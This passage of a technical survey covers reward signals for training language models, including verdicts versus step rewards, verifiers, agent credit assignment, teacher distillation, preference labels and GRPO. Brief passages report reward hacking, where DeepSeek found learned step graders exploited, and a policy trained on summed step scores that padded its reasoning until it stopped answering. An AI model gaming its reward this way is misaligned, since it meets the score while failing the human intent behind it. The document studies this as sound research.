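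A language model that works token by token is like the second version, because its state is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues point out that coverage of states and actions here essentially reduces to coverage of whole rollouts. Their theorem still holds, but $C$ can grow exponentially with length.

Emadi gives the same reason why the theorem does not remove the critical horizon. Suppose a policy gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes 100 steps without a mistake in only 0.6% of rollouts, whereas a perfect policy always does, so $C$ is at least 169. For 200 steps, $C$ is at least 28,500. Bounded state-action coverage is therefore the assumption that reconciles the two results. Learning from verdicts takes only polynomially more data if $C$ stays moderate as tasks get longer, but the theorem does not guarantee this when $C$ grows exponentially.

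For pass-or-fail verdicts, $C$ can equal $1/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This is because one version of Jia and colleagues' result needs coverage only of the best policy, and the filtered model raises the probability of every passing response by a factor of exactly $1/p$. This factor is 4 when the pass rate is 25% and a million when it is one in a million. Final verdicts should therefore work well on tasks the policy already completes fairly often, which fits the experiments on strong base models.

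The two results also define step rewards differently. Jia and colleagues assume that the step rewards add up to the total reward. If the only true reward is for the final answer, every earlier step has a reward of zero, and marking it adds no information. Emadi's marks indicate whether each step is valid, which the verdict may not show. In the running example, rollout B reaches the right answer with a false justification, which a validity mark would reveal but dividing the verdict among the steps would not.

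Even in short tasks, learning from total rewards can take far more data than learning from step rewards. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the polynomial guarantee to policies that collect their own data, again under a coverage condition. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the reward depends on $d$ features. Learning it from step rewards takes on the order of $d^2$ rollouts, while learning it from totals takes a number exponential in $d$. The difficulty in this case comes from the shape of the reward, since the signal has only two steps over which to fade.

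### Training a verifier and training a policy

The best-known evidence for step labels concerns verifiers, which are models that judge solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a verifier on human labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. For each of 500 test problems, the verifier chose the solution it rated highest from many candidates, and 78.2% of its choices were correct. On recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions per question, 72.9% of its choices were correct, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final outcomes.

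Those two verifiers had different training sets, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with smaller models. They used the large verifier instead of people to label the same solutions both by step and by outcome, and the models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Labelling stopped at the first mistake, so the only information the step labels added to the outcome was where each incorrect solution first went wrong. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found similar final performance from step and outcome labels on easier, grade-school problems.

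None of this shows that step rewards train a better policy, because the model that wrote the solutions never changed. In this setting, a verifier's mistake does harm only if one of the sampled solutions benefits from it. But a policy trained on the verifier's scores gradually shifts towards whatever scores well, including solutions that the verifier scores highly by mistake.

DeepSeek dropped step-level reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises the company's report, the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned step grader inevitably leads to reward hacking and needs its own retraining pipeline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking as exploiting flaws in a reward to score highly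 without meeting the human intention behind it, and reports seeing this with a learned reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning an early attempt are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

A verifier may not need step labels to learn to judge steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, asked a model to reason about a solution, mark each step and then predict whether the whole solution was correct. The reward depended only on that prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first faulty step.

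Fan and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on how much the model's written reasoning $Z$ reveals about the true step marks $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\ge H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

Here $D$ is the solution's true outcome, $R$ is what the model has worked out before it starts reasoning, $P_e$ is its error rate on outcomes and $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Suppose the solution is initially as likely to be right as wrong, the model ends up misjudging the outcome 10% of the time, and knowing all the step marks would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The reasoning must then contain at least $1-0.47-0.1=0.43$ bits about the steps, where 0.47 is $H_b(0.1)$. This lower bound can never exceed 1 bit per solution, although the reasoning may contain more.

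It also weakens when the model can guess the outcome without checking the steps, or when the steps only loosely determine the outcome. On tasks with tool-using agents, where the outcome depends less closely on the steps, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

This supports the view that a few well-chosen bits can be enough, since 3,200 binary labels carry at most 3,200 bits, no matter how many times training reuses them. As with the 13-parameter adapter, the model must already have had most of the ability it needed.

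### Which turns should get the credit

Tool-using agents offer a direct test of whether step information helps a policy. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the retail tasks in τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change orders in a database. A program checks the final state of the database and can return a pass-or-fail verdict or a continuous score based on how many fields are correct. It can also show which turns moved the database closer to the goal.

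For each random seed, the researchers collected one batch of rollouts from Qwen3-14B, with six rollouts on each of eight tasks, and used it to train every version of the policy. They gave each version a single GRPO update, because after that the versions would start to collect different data. They then measured the share of required database changes that each version got right on 19 held-out tasks.

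| Reward, and the turns that get the credit | Seeds | Mean score | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5 | 0.522 | – |
| Verdict, all turns | 5 | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Continuous score, all turns | 5 | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Three-level score, all turns | 5 | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Continuous score, turns with visible progress | 5 | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Continuous score, random turns | 4 | 0.513 | −0.016 |

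The continuous score beat the verdict by 0.079 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.149) and was ahead with four of the five seeds. Rounding it to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage, and the three-level score beat the verdict with every seed. Most of the benefit therefore came from partial credit, and fine distinctions added very little. On average, 35% of the groups gave no learning signal with verdicts, compared with 10% with the denser rewards.

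Giving credit only to the turns that made visible progress lowered scores. Suppose a rollout has eight turns and an advantage of +1. Ordinary GRPO applies +1 to every turn, whereas the targeted version divides it among the turns that made visible progress. The targeted version used more information from the checker, but it scored 0.053 lower than ordinary GRPO and did worse on every seed. Moving the same credit to random turns made no clear difference. On the four seeds with both versions, the random version scored 0.014 higher than the targeted one, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

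Zhou and colleagues attribute this to coverage. In 98% of the rollouts, all the visible progress fell on one turn, the final change to the database. But success took five to eight tool calls, because the agent had to identify the customer, retrieve the order and find the replacement product before it could make an exchange. In every successful rollout, the final change used details returned by earlier lookups. Lookups don't alter the database, so the targeted version gave them no credit. Choosing a random turn was no worse, since that also left out most of the calls.

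The progress marks also gave the policy very little information beyond the total. If the credit almost always belongs to the final change, its location is predictable and carries close to zero bits. This is an extreme case of one mark predicting the others.

These scores are noisy. When the researchers re-evaluated four of the trained policies, the scores changed by −0.042 to +0.159. Evaluating all versions in one batch removes the variation they share, but not the randomness in each policy's responses. The finding that verdict training made the model worse than no training is therefore tentative.

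Larger experiments on BFCL, another tool-use benchmark, give better evidence about concentrating credit on certain steps. BFCL's checker inspects the state after every turn but detects only about two of the five or six necessary steps. With ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-using model from the Llama family, restricting credit to the detected steps lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points across 32 seeds (interval 3.3 to 6.3).

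A further test with 20 seeds held the total amount of credit fixed. Putting it all on one turn lowered the score by 4.8 points compared with spreading it evenly over all turns. Putting it on the visible steps lowered the score by 1.7 points, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and putting it on every tool call did not lower the score. Giving each turn the full advantage, as GRPO normally does, raised the score by 3.3 points compared with dividing it evenly. Visible steps therefore scored 5.0 points below full credit in this test, with about two-thirds of the gap due to the smaller total amount of credit and a third due to poor coverage.

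Zhou and colleagues expect targeted credit to help once the checker can verify most of the necessary steps separately. In a small simulated task, they varied the share of necessary steps that the checker could verify. Targeted credit was 0.43 behind uniform credit when the checker could verify none of them and 0.36 ahead when it could verify all of them, and it pulled ahead at a share of about 0.8. The checker could verify a share of about 0.15 on τ²-bench and 0.4 on BFCL. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's checker extra information about the correct lookups, targeted credit still didn't beat uniform credit, so the crossover has only appeared in simulation.

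Another option is to credit each turn with its own progress plus the progress that comes after it. A lookup then gets some of the reward for the database change it makes possible. On BFCL with Qwen3-8B, this scored 4.5 points higher than credit on visible steps alone (interval 0.3 to 8.7) and about the same as full coverage. These results also come from a single update with five seeds. *DeepSeekMath* uses the same kind of sum for its step rewards, but this method can fail badly over a longer run.

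### Rewards for every step and every token

The densest reward in common use comes from a teacher, meaning a stronger language model that scores every token the policy writes. This method is called on-policy distillation, because the training text comes from the policy itself. The reward for token $y_t$ compares the probabilities that the teacher $\pi_T$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$ gave it:

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

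If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gave it 0.25, the reward is +1 in base-2 logarithms. If the teacher gave it 0.01 and the policy 0.5, the reward is −5.6. The average reward over the tokens the policy might write at that point is minus the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher, so it is highest when the policy matches the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* presents per-token rewards from a teacher model as a remedy for the fixed number of bits that a verdict carries per episode. A verdict can show that the answer 21 is wrong, but not whether the model mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic mistake. Per-token rewards can show where the response departs from what the teacher would write. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), Thinking Machines reproduced Qwen3's distillation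 recipe with a fraction of the compute used by reinforcement learning.

However, the extra bits describe the teacher's habits, and only some of those habits affect whether an answer is right. The method also requires a teacher that is already better at the task, while a verdict can be given with only a way to check answers.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, compared a pass-or-fail verdict, a score for each step, and a reward for each token from a teacher model, Qwen3-8B. It used each reward to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH problems in the same GRPO loop. The step scores came from Math-Shepherd, a learned grader that estimates whether a step is on a path to a correct answer. The project tested each reward with five LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning, with three seeds per setting, for 54 runs in total.

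The experiment tested whether denser rewards need larger adapters. Rank-1 LoRA had already matched full fine-tuning with pass-or-fail verdicts, but step and token rewards might have needed a larger adapter if they carried far more information. The table gives accuracy in percent, from a starting point of 37.5%.

| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, end of training | 55.0 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
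| Per step, best checkpoint | 46.7 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Per token, end of training | 42.7 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

Adapter rank made no clear difference with any of the rewards. Gernitis concludes that the adapter size needed depends on the stability of training, not on the information in the reward. The runs were probably too short to test this. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.1 million parameters and can store roughly 2.2 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Each run had 100 steps, with 16 rollouts per step of at most 1,536 tokens each, or at most 2.5 million tokens. Even if the policy had learned a full bit from every token, the teacher's rewards would barely have filled the smallest adapter. The 1,600 pass-or-fail verdicts would have needed less than a thousandth of its capacity.

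The test set had only 100 problems, so each accuracy figure has an error of about 5 percentage points. The rank-4 verdict setting averaged only 46.7% and varied widely between seeds. The experiment therefore can't rule out small effects of rank. It also covers only one model and one kind of task.

The collapse under step rewards is much clearer. In all 18 of those runs, accuracy peaked between steps 20 and 40 and then fell to about zero by step 80. The policy wrote more and more reasoning steps until it reached the token limit, and it stopped giving an answer.

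The cause was how the training loop added up the rewards. It treated every new line as a step and, like *DeepSeekMath*, weighted each token by the sum of the normalised scores from that token onwards. If every step scores 0.5 above the group's average, the first token of a 3-step response gets a weight of 1.5, while the first token of a 30-step response gets 15. This rewards the policy for writing more plausible-looking steps. Math-Shepherd scores steps without access to the correct answer, so its scores don't force the policy to finish.

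Long sums also made the updates unstable before the responses got longer. The standard deviation of the advantages peaked at about 9, compared with 0.64 for verdicts and 1.0 for teacher rewards. This peak came at step 28 on average, when responses were still a normal length. The responses reached the token limit at about step 70, and accuracy collapsed at about step 79. Gernitis compares the large advantages to a ninefold increase in the learning rate.

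Teacher rewards were denser but caused no collapse. Responses trained with them also grew towards the token limit, because the teacher's solutions were about four times as long as the student's, but they still ended in an answer. The training loop used each teacher reward on its own and didn't add up the later ones, so the comparison changes how credit is assigned as well as how dense the reward is. Accuracy with the teacher was still rising when training ended, so 100 steps were too few to show whether it would have overtaken accuracy with the verdict. Over the same number of rollouts, though, the verdict improved accuracy more than a separate reward for every token did.

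### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Rewarding each step with the change it makes in the probability of eventual success removes the incentive to write extra steps. If two steps raise that probability from 0.4 to 0.7 and then to 1, they earn 0.3 each. Twenty steps that made the same progress would also earn 0.6 in total. Jia and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind, calculated for any reference policy, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. They also prove that rewarding each step with the probability itself can lead to a worse policy. Math-Shepherd's scores are closer to the probability than to the change in it.

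These probabilities are hard to estimate. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each rollout at five points and had the policy finish it four times from each cut. They used the share of those continuations that reached the right answer as their estimate of the chance of success at that point. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, adding this reward to the verdict raised the score by 1.5 points (interval 1.0 to 2.1) compared with using the verdict alone for the same number of updates.

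The lead disappeared when both methods had the same number of tokens or the same training time. The continuations used 91% of all the tokens, so ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50 with the same number of tokens. Ordinary GRPO finished 14.3 points ahead at equal tokens and 7.8 ahead at equal training time. Using one continuation per cut instead of four narrowed the gap at equal training time to 2.2 points. None of the four dense rewards that Singh and colleagues tested beat the verdict at equal training time.

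From the number of verdicts alone, one would expect the opposite, because the step rewards used almost twice as many verdicts per token. Five cuts with four continuations each add 20 verdicts to the rollout's own. The continuations are about half as long as a full rollout on average, so all 21 verdicts take about as many tokens as 11 ordinary rollouts, which would have provided only 11 verdicts. But many of the 21 verdicts concerned the same partial solution, and the policy trained only on the original rollouts.

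Step rewards could compare better on longer tasks. These rollouts had at most 380 tokens, and the deficit at equal tokens fell from 14.3 to 6.6 points in an experiment that allowed 768. Emadi's result suggests that step rewards should be most useful when hundreds of steps separate a mistake from the verdict, and neither experiment had nearly that many. But continuations take more tokens as rollouts get longer, so a few well-placed checks would probably be a better use of tokens than an estimate at every step.

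## What a pairwise preference label carries

Preference labels don't require a scale or an answer key, so developers use them for essays, advice and other work that a program can't check. Researchers disagree about how much training loses when a label records only which of two responses is preferred, and not by how much.

### From a difference in quality to a label

Reward models are normally trained using the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B as $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r$ is a response's hidden quality. This probability depends only on the difference in quality. Adding 5 to the quality of every response to a prompt would change none of the probabilities, so the labels carry no information about how good the responses are in absolute terms.

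Like a verdict, a label carries at most one bit, and usually much less, because labellers often pick the worse response. If either response is equally likely to be the better one, and a labeller picks the better one with probability $q$, the label carries $1-H(q)$ bits about which is better, where $H$ is the binary entropy, as for a verdict.

| Difference in quality | Labels that favour the better response | Bits about which is better |
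|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.87 |

At a difference of 1, two labellers would agree only 61% of the time. Each label multiplies the odds in favour of the response it picks by about 2.7, so a lead of three labels gives odds of 20 to 1. Reaching that lead takes about six labels on average. Learning the size of the difference takes many more, since measuring a 73% preference rate to within about 5 percentage points requires roughly 80 labels.

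A full ranking of $K$ responses can take $K!$ forms, so it carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, which is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 for nine. Splitting a ranking of nine into pairs gives 36 labels, but these carry at most about half a bit each on average, because many of them follow from the others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the label for A and C adds no information.

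Rankings can also show disagreements that pairwise labels miss. Suppose half of the labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, just as it would if everyone ranked at random, but the full rankings show that B never comes first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels can't identify different types of labeller, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

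Even a perfect ranking omits how far apart the scores are. Scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 produce the same ranking as 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

### From labels to a reward model's scores

A reward model trained on preference labels gives continuous scores, which might seem to restore the missing distances. But the scores can't contain more information about the labellers' standard than went into the reward model. Let $X$ be that standard, $L$ the labels, $M$ the language model from which the reward model starts, and $R$ the finished reward model. Training computes $R$ from $L$ and $M$, so the data processing inequality gives

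$$I(R;X) \le I(L,M;X) = I(M;X) + I(L;X\mid M).$$

The first term on the right is what the model learned about people's standards from earlier training, and the second is what the labels add. The same limit applies to all the scores together, provided the policy has no other access to the standard.

For example, a dataset of 77,000 labelled pairs carries at most 77,000 bits, or about 12,000 if the responses in every pair differ by 1 in quality. A training run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would need 5.3 million scores from the reward model. The 12,000 bits come to at most about 0.002 bits per rollout, however precise the scores are, because the reward model reuses the same information from the labels to score each new response.

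Earlier training can make up for some of this, because a model already trained on a lot of text about what people value needs fewer labels to learn what these labellers want. It can also introduce preferences that the labellers never expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. For the Gemma-based models, on average, five of the top ten answers concerned relationships with others (such as "Love") and none concerned individual goals. For the Llama-based models, 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned individual goals (such as "Freedom"). The difference remained when the models were trained in the same way on the same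 preference data, and the researchers traced it to the word probabilities of the pretrained models.

A reward model can only lose information from the preference labels it is trained on, yet training a policy through one usually works better in practice than training directly on the labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods lead to the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. The best-supported explanation they find for the practical difference is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from the labels, which makes their information easier to use because reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that a simple judge would rate highly.

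### When order misleads

Labels can lead training astray even if they are unlimited and free of error, as Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering questions, and later training as learning which strategy to use when. The model can't distinguish every question from every other, so it sometimes has to use one strategy for a mixed group. Here is a version of their example with specific numbers for the quality of each strategy's answers:

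| Question | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | A, C, B |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | B, C, A |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | |

C is the best strategy overall, although it never comes first. Earlier research showed that standard preference training is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that here gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training selects A. A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem, because no algorithm can tell from the orders alone whether A or C is best. If C's answers had a quality of only 0.1 on every question, all three orders would stay the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice.

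The general theorem is that for any pretrained model with $S$ strategies and any training algorithm, there is a set of true qualities for which the best achievable policy is better than the trained one by a factor of at least about $\sqrt{S}$. With 100 strategies, that is on the order of tenfold. The theorem holds when there are far more possible questions than strategies or internal representations. It describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the gap is this large on real tasks.

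Errors in the labels can help show how much better one response is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula above, the rate at which labellers prefer a response depends on how much better it is, so enough repeated labels would recover the gap in quality. Error-free labels would be the same every time and reveal only the order. But a developer has to know how the error rate relates to quality. Zhao and colleagues also analyse a version of Bradley–Terry in which the chance of preferring A is $r_A/(r_A+r_B)$. Qualities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one question produce a 90% rate, and so do qualities of 0.09 and 0.01 on another, so the labels can't show which question matters more. In this version the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $S$.

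A few scores would remove most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor, using a number of scores that grows only with the square of $\log S$.

They suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to reconsider its reasoning, resembles strategy C because it is seldom the best choice on a particular question but is reliable overall. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro two correct responses to each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without, and it chose the direct response in a substantial majority of cases. This evidence is only suggestive, because the labels came from Gemini rather than people and both responses were always correct. Backtracking should be preferred more often when the direct response is wrong.

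### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion with a shorter proof. Their proof compares two models, one better on a medical question and the other better on a question of style. Two developers agree about which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. The developers' labels are identical, so any algorithm that uses only labels must give both the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

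Repeated labels for the same pair wouldn't necessarily show how much better one response is. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this from how often people prefer that response, but the rate measures how clearly people can see a difference, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, and an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, so the model would assign both improvements about the same value. In any case, preference datasets typically contain only one label per pair.

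Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than giving an ordinary label. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained only on which response was preferred. This shows that the amounts contain predictable information about the strength of preferences, but the comparison favours the model trained on amounts, because the test measured the same quantity.

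Three experiments compared training on the payments with training on ordinary labels. They used DPO for the labels and, for the payments, a modified version of DPO that fits the size of each payment.

- In a choice between two models that differed on only three prompts, training on payments favoured the model that the labeller preferred overall in 90.3% of cases, compared with 83.3% for labels.
- With an existing reward model standing in for true quality, training on exact differences in quality raised the average reward 50% higher than training on order did. It was further ahead after 2,000 steps than training on order was after 14,000.
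- With the real payments and ordinary chatbot training, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted the test pairs by payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%.

The second experiment gives an upper limit on the benefit, because its distances had no human error in them. The third is more realistic, and its gain is small. Training on payments improved results on the pairs that mattered most to labellers but did worse on questions of style, as expected if it gave those questions less weight. The labellers also stated what they would pay without having to pay it.

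### Why people may compare better than they score

Direct comparisons can be more informative than scores, as *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) explains. An order calculated from someone's scores can't carry more information than the scores themselves, because of the data processing inequality. But a person who compares two things directly doesn't score each one and then subtract. The comparison is a separate measurement, and its errors may be smaller than the errors in the scores.

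They tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of seven experiments, 100 workers answered the same questions, some by comparing pairs and others by giving numbers. The researchers converted the numbers to an order. The table gives results from the study's later version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015). The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their error is the rate at which workers disagreed.

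| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
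| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate than scoring in six of the seven tasks and faster in all of them. For the circles, comparisons had an error rate of 6%, which corresponds to about 0.67 bits per pair about which circle is larger. Scores converted to an order had an error rate of 17%, which corresponds to 0.34 bits. Workers who compared therefore supplied twice as much information about the order in about half the time. The advantage was small for several other tasks, and converting the scores to an order discarded any information about how far apart the items were.

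To work out which method gives better estimates of the qualities themselves, Shah and colleagues treat a score as the true quality plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. A comparison is the sign of the true difference plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. When there are enough measurements, spread evenly over the items, the error of the best estimate depends on the number of items and measurements in the same way for both methods. Only the noise and the range of qualities determine which is better:

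$$\text{comparisons win if } b_u\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2, \qquad \text{scores win if } b_\ell\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2.$$

The factors $b_u$ and $b_\ell$ depend on $\sigma$ and the range of qualities. The proof doesn't cover the wide gap between the two conditions. With the constants in the 2014 paper, $b_u$ is at least 80, so comparisons are guaranteed to do better than scores only if scores have at least 80 times the noise variance.

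A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful boundary when there are many items of similar quality. Comparisons are then more informative than scores if $\sigma^2$ is less than $4/\pi$, or about 1.27, times $\sigma_c^2$. If people compared items by silently scoring both and subtracting, the two errors would add up and $\sigma^2$ would be $2\sigma_c^2$. Scores would then be more informative, as the data processing inequality requires. For comparisons to be more informative, seeing the items side by side has to remove more than about a third of that variance.

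Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time. For distances between cities, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). Their error was somewhat lower than that of scores for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and about the same for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). These are mostly simple quantities, and people who label long chatbot responses may behave differently.

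The experiments are compatible with the arguments for scores because they concern a different problem. People may order two responses to one prompt more accurately by comparing them, but that order doesn't show whether an improvement on this prompt is worth a loss on another. Asking what someone would pay to replace one response with the other combines comparison and scoring, since the labeller sees both responses and puts an amount on the difference. Shah and colleagues analyse such numerical differences in theory, but the workers in their experiments gave scores only to single items.

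### When Bradley–Terry is false

No set of scores can reproduce preferences that go in a circle. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, perhaps because a different attribute stands out in each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the closest Bradley–Terry fit, which minimises the KL divergence between the true preference rates and the rates the scores imply, averaged over the pairs in the data. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) also uses a closest fit to evaluate language models when the Bradley–Terry model is false, but defines it by squared error in the log-odds.

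If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives A, B and C the same score. Each label carried 0.12 bits about a real preference, but the scores contain none of that information. If the data contain only the first two pairs, the fit puts A above B and B above C. It predicts that 84% of labellers will prefer A to C, but only 30% do. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare as well as on what the labellers prefer.

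Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They changed a set of preferences so that Bradley–Terry no longer fitted them exactly, but the closest Bradley–Terry model stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training approached the same scores on both sets. The average error in the predicted preference rates was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the changed ones, and more data can't remove all of the error for the changed set.

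They also show that the choice of pairs matters when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Learning is easier if the responses differ clearly in quality and if the comparisons link the responses that the reward model will later score. In one comparison, reward models were each trained on 10,000 pairs from one of four public datasets, so the labels in each training set could carry at most 10,000 bits. The models ordered between 74% and 82% of pairs correctly on a common test set. Training on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the test prompts and responses, gave the best results.

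### Recovering strength from other signals

Labellers may reveal how strong a preference is without stating it, for instance by choosing faster when the difference is large. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such signals to rank comparisons from strongest to weakest. It can rank each labeller's comparisons separately, because some people choose faster than others. The reward model then learns to give larger score differences to stronger preferences. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data.

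Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people labelled each pair of responses. Real response times performed poorly, possibly because they included time the labellers spent explaining their choices and rating several attributes. Using labellers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Using agreement among the four labellers raised it by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.

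Measuring agreement requires several labels for every pair. With four labels, the number favouring one response can take five values, so it carries at most 2.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single label. Agreement also doesn't resolve Whitfill and Slocum's objection, because four labellers may be as unanimous about a spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice.

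## What GRPO does to pass-or-fail rewards

GRPO's normalisation loses very little of the information in pass-or-fail verdicts, but it changes how strongly each problem influences the policy. Silent groups, whose verdicts all agree, have no influence.

### Which patterns of verdicts survive

A group of $G$ rollouts can produce $2^G$ patterns of verdicts, or 256 for a group of eight. If a group contains both passes and fails, the passes get positive advantages and the fails get negative ones, so the signs of the advantages determine every verdict. Only the all-pass and all-fail patterns become indistinguishable, because both give advantages of zero.

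Merging the all-pass and all-fail patterns loses at most 1 bit per group, and usually far less. If the policy passes half the time, eight verdicts carry up to 8 bits, and merging loses 0.008 bits on average because unanimous groups are rare. At a pass rate of 5%, unanimous groups are common, but nearly all of them are all-fail, so merging loses almost no information. It loses a full bit only when all-pass and all-fail are equally likely and no other pattern can occur, as with the strict or lenient grader and four unboxed answers.

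Counting bits understates what is lost when all the verdicts in a group agree. An observer could infer that agreement from the zero update, but the policy's weights stay the same, and the rollouts took as much computing power to generate as any others.

### The group-standard-deviation identity

For groups with both passes and fails, the update has a simple form. Let $u_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$ be the direction that makes rollout $i$ more likely, and suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts pass. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

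$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Each pass has an advantage of $(1-k/G)/\sigma$ and each fail has one of $-(k/G)/\sigma$. Let $\bar u_+$ be the average direction for the passes and $\bar u_-$ the average for the fails. The update is then

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i u_i = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\sigma}\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-) = \sigma\,(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-),$$

where the last step uses $k(G-k)/G^2 = \sigma^2$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any group size and any model, but it covers only the first update on a fresh batch and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

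Here is how it works for a group of eight:

- With one pass, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{7}/8 = 0.33$. The pass gets an advantage of +2.65 and each fail gets −0.38.
- With four passes, $\sigma$ is 0.5, its highest possible value. The passes get +1 and the fails get −1.
- With eight passes, $\sigma$ is 0 and there is no update.

The policy therefore moves most when the group splits evenly, although a lone pass has a larger advantage than any one of four passes. Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the size of the update. This is slightly too strong, because the size also depends on the length of $\bar u_+ - \bar u_-$, which varies from group to group. With a single pass, this difference is also very noisy because $\bar u_+$ comes from just one rollout.

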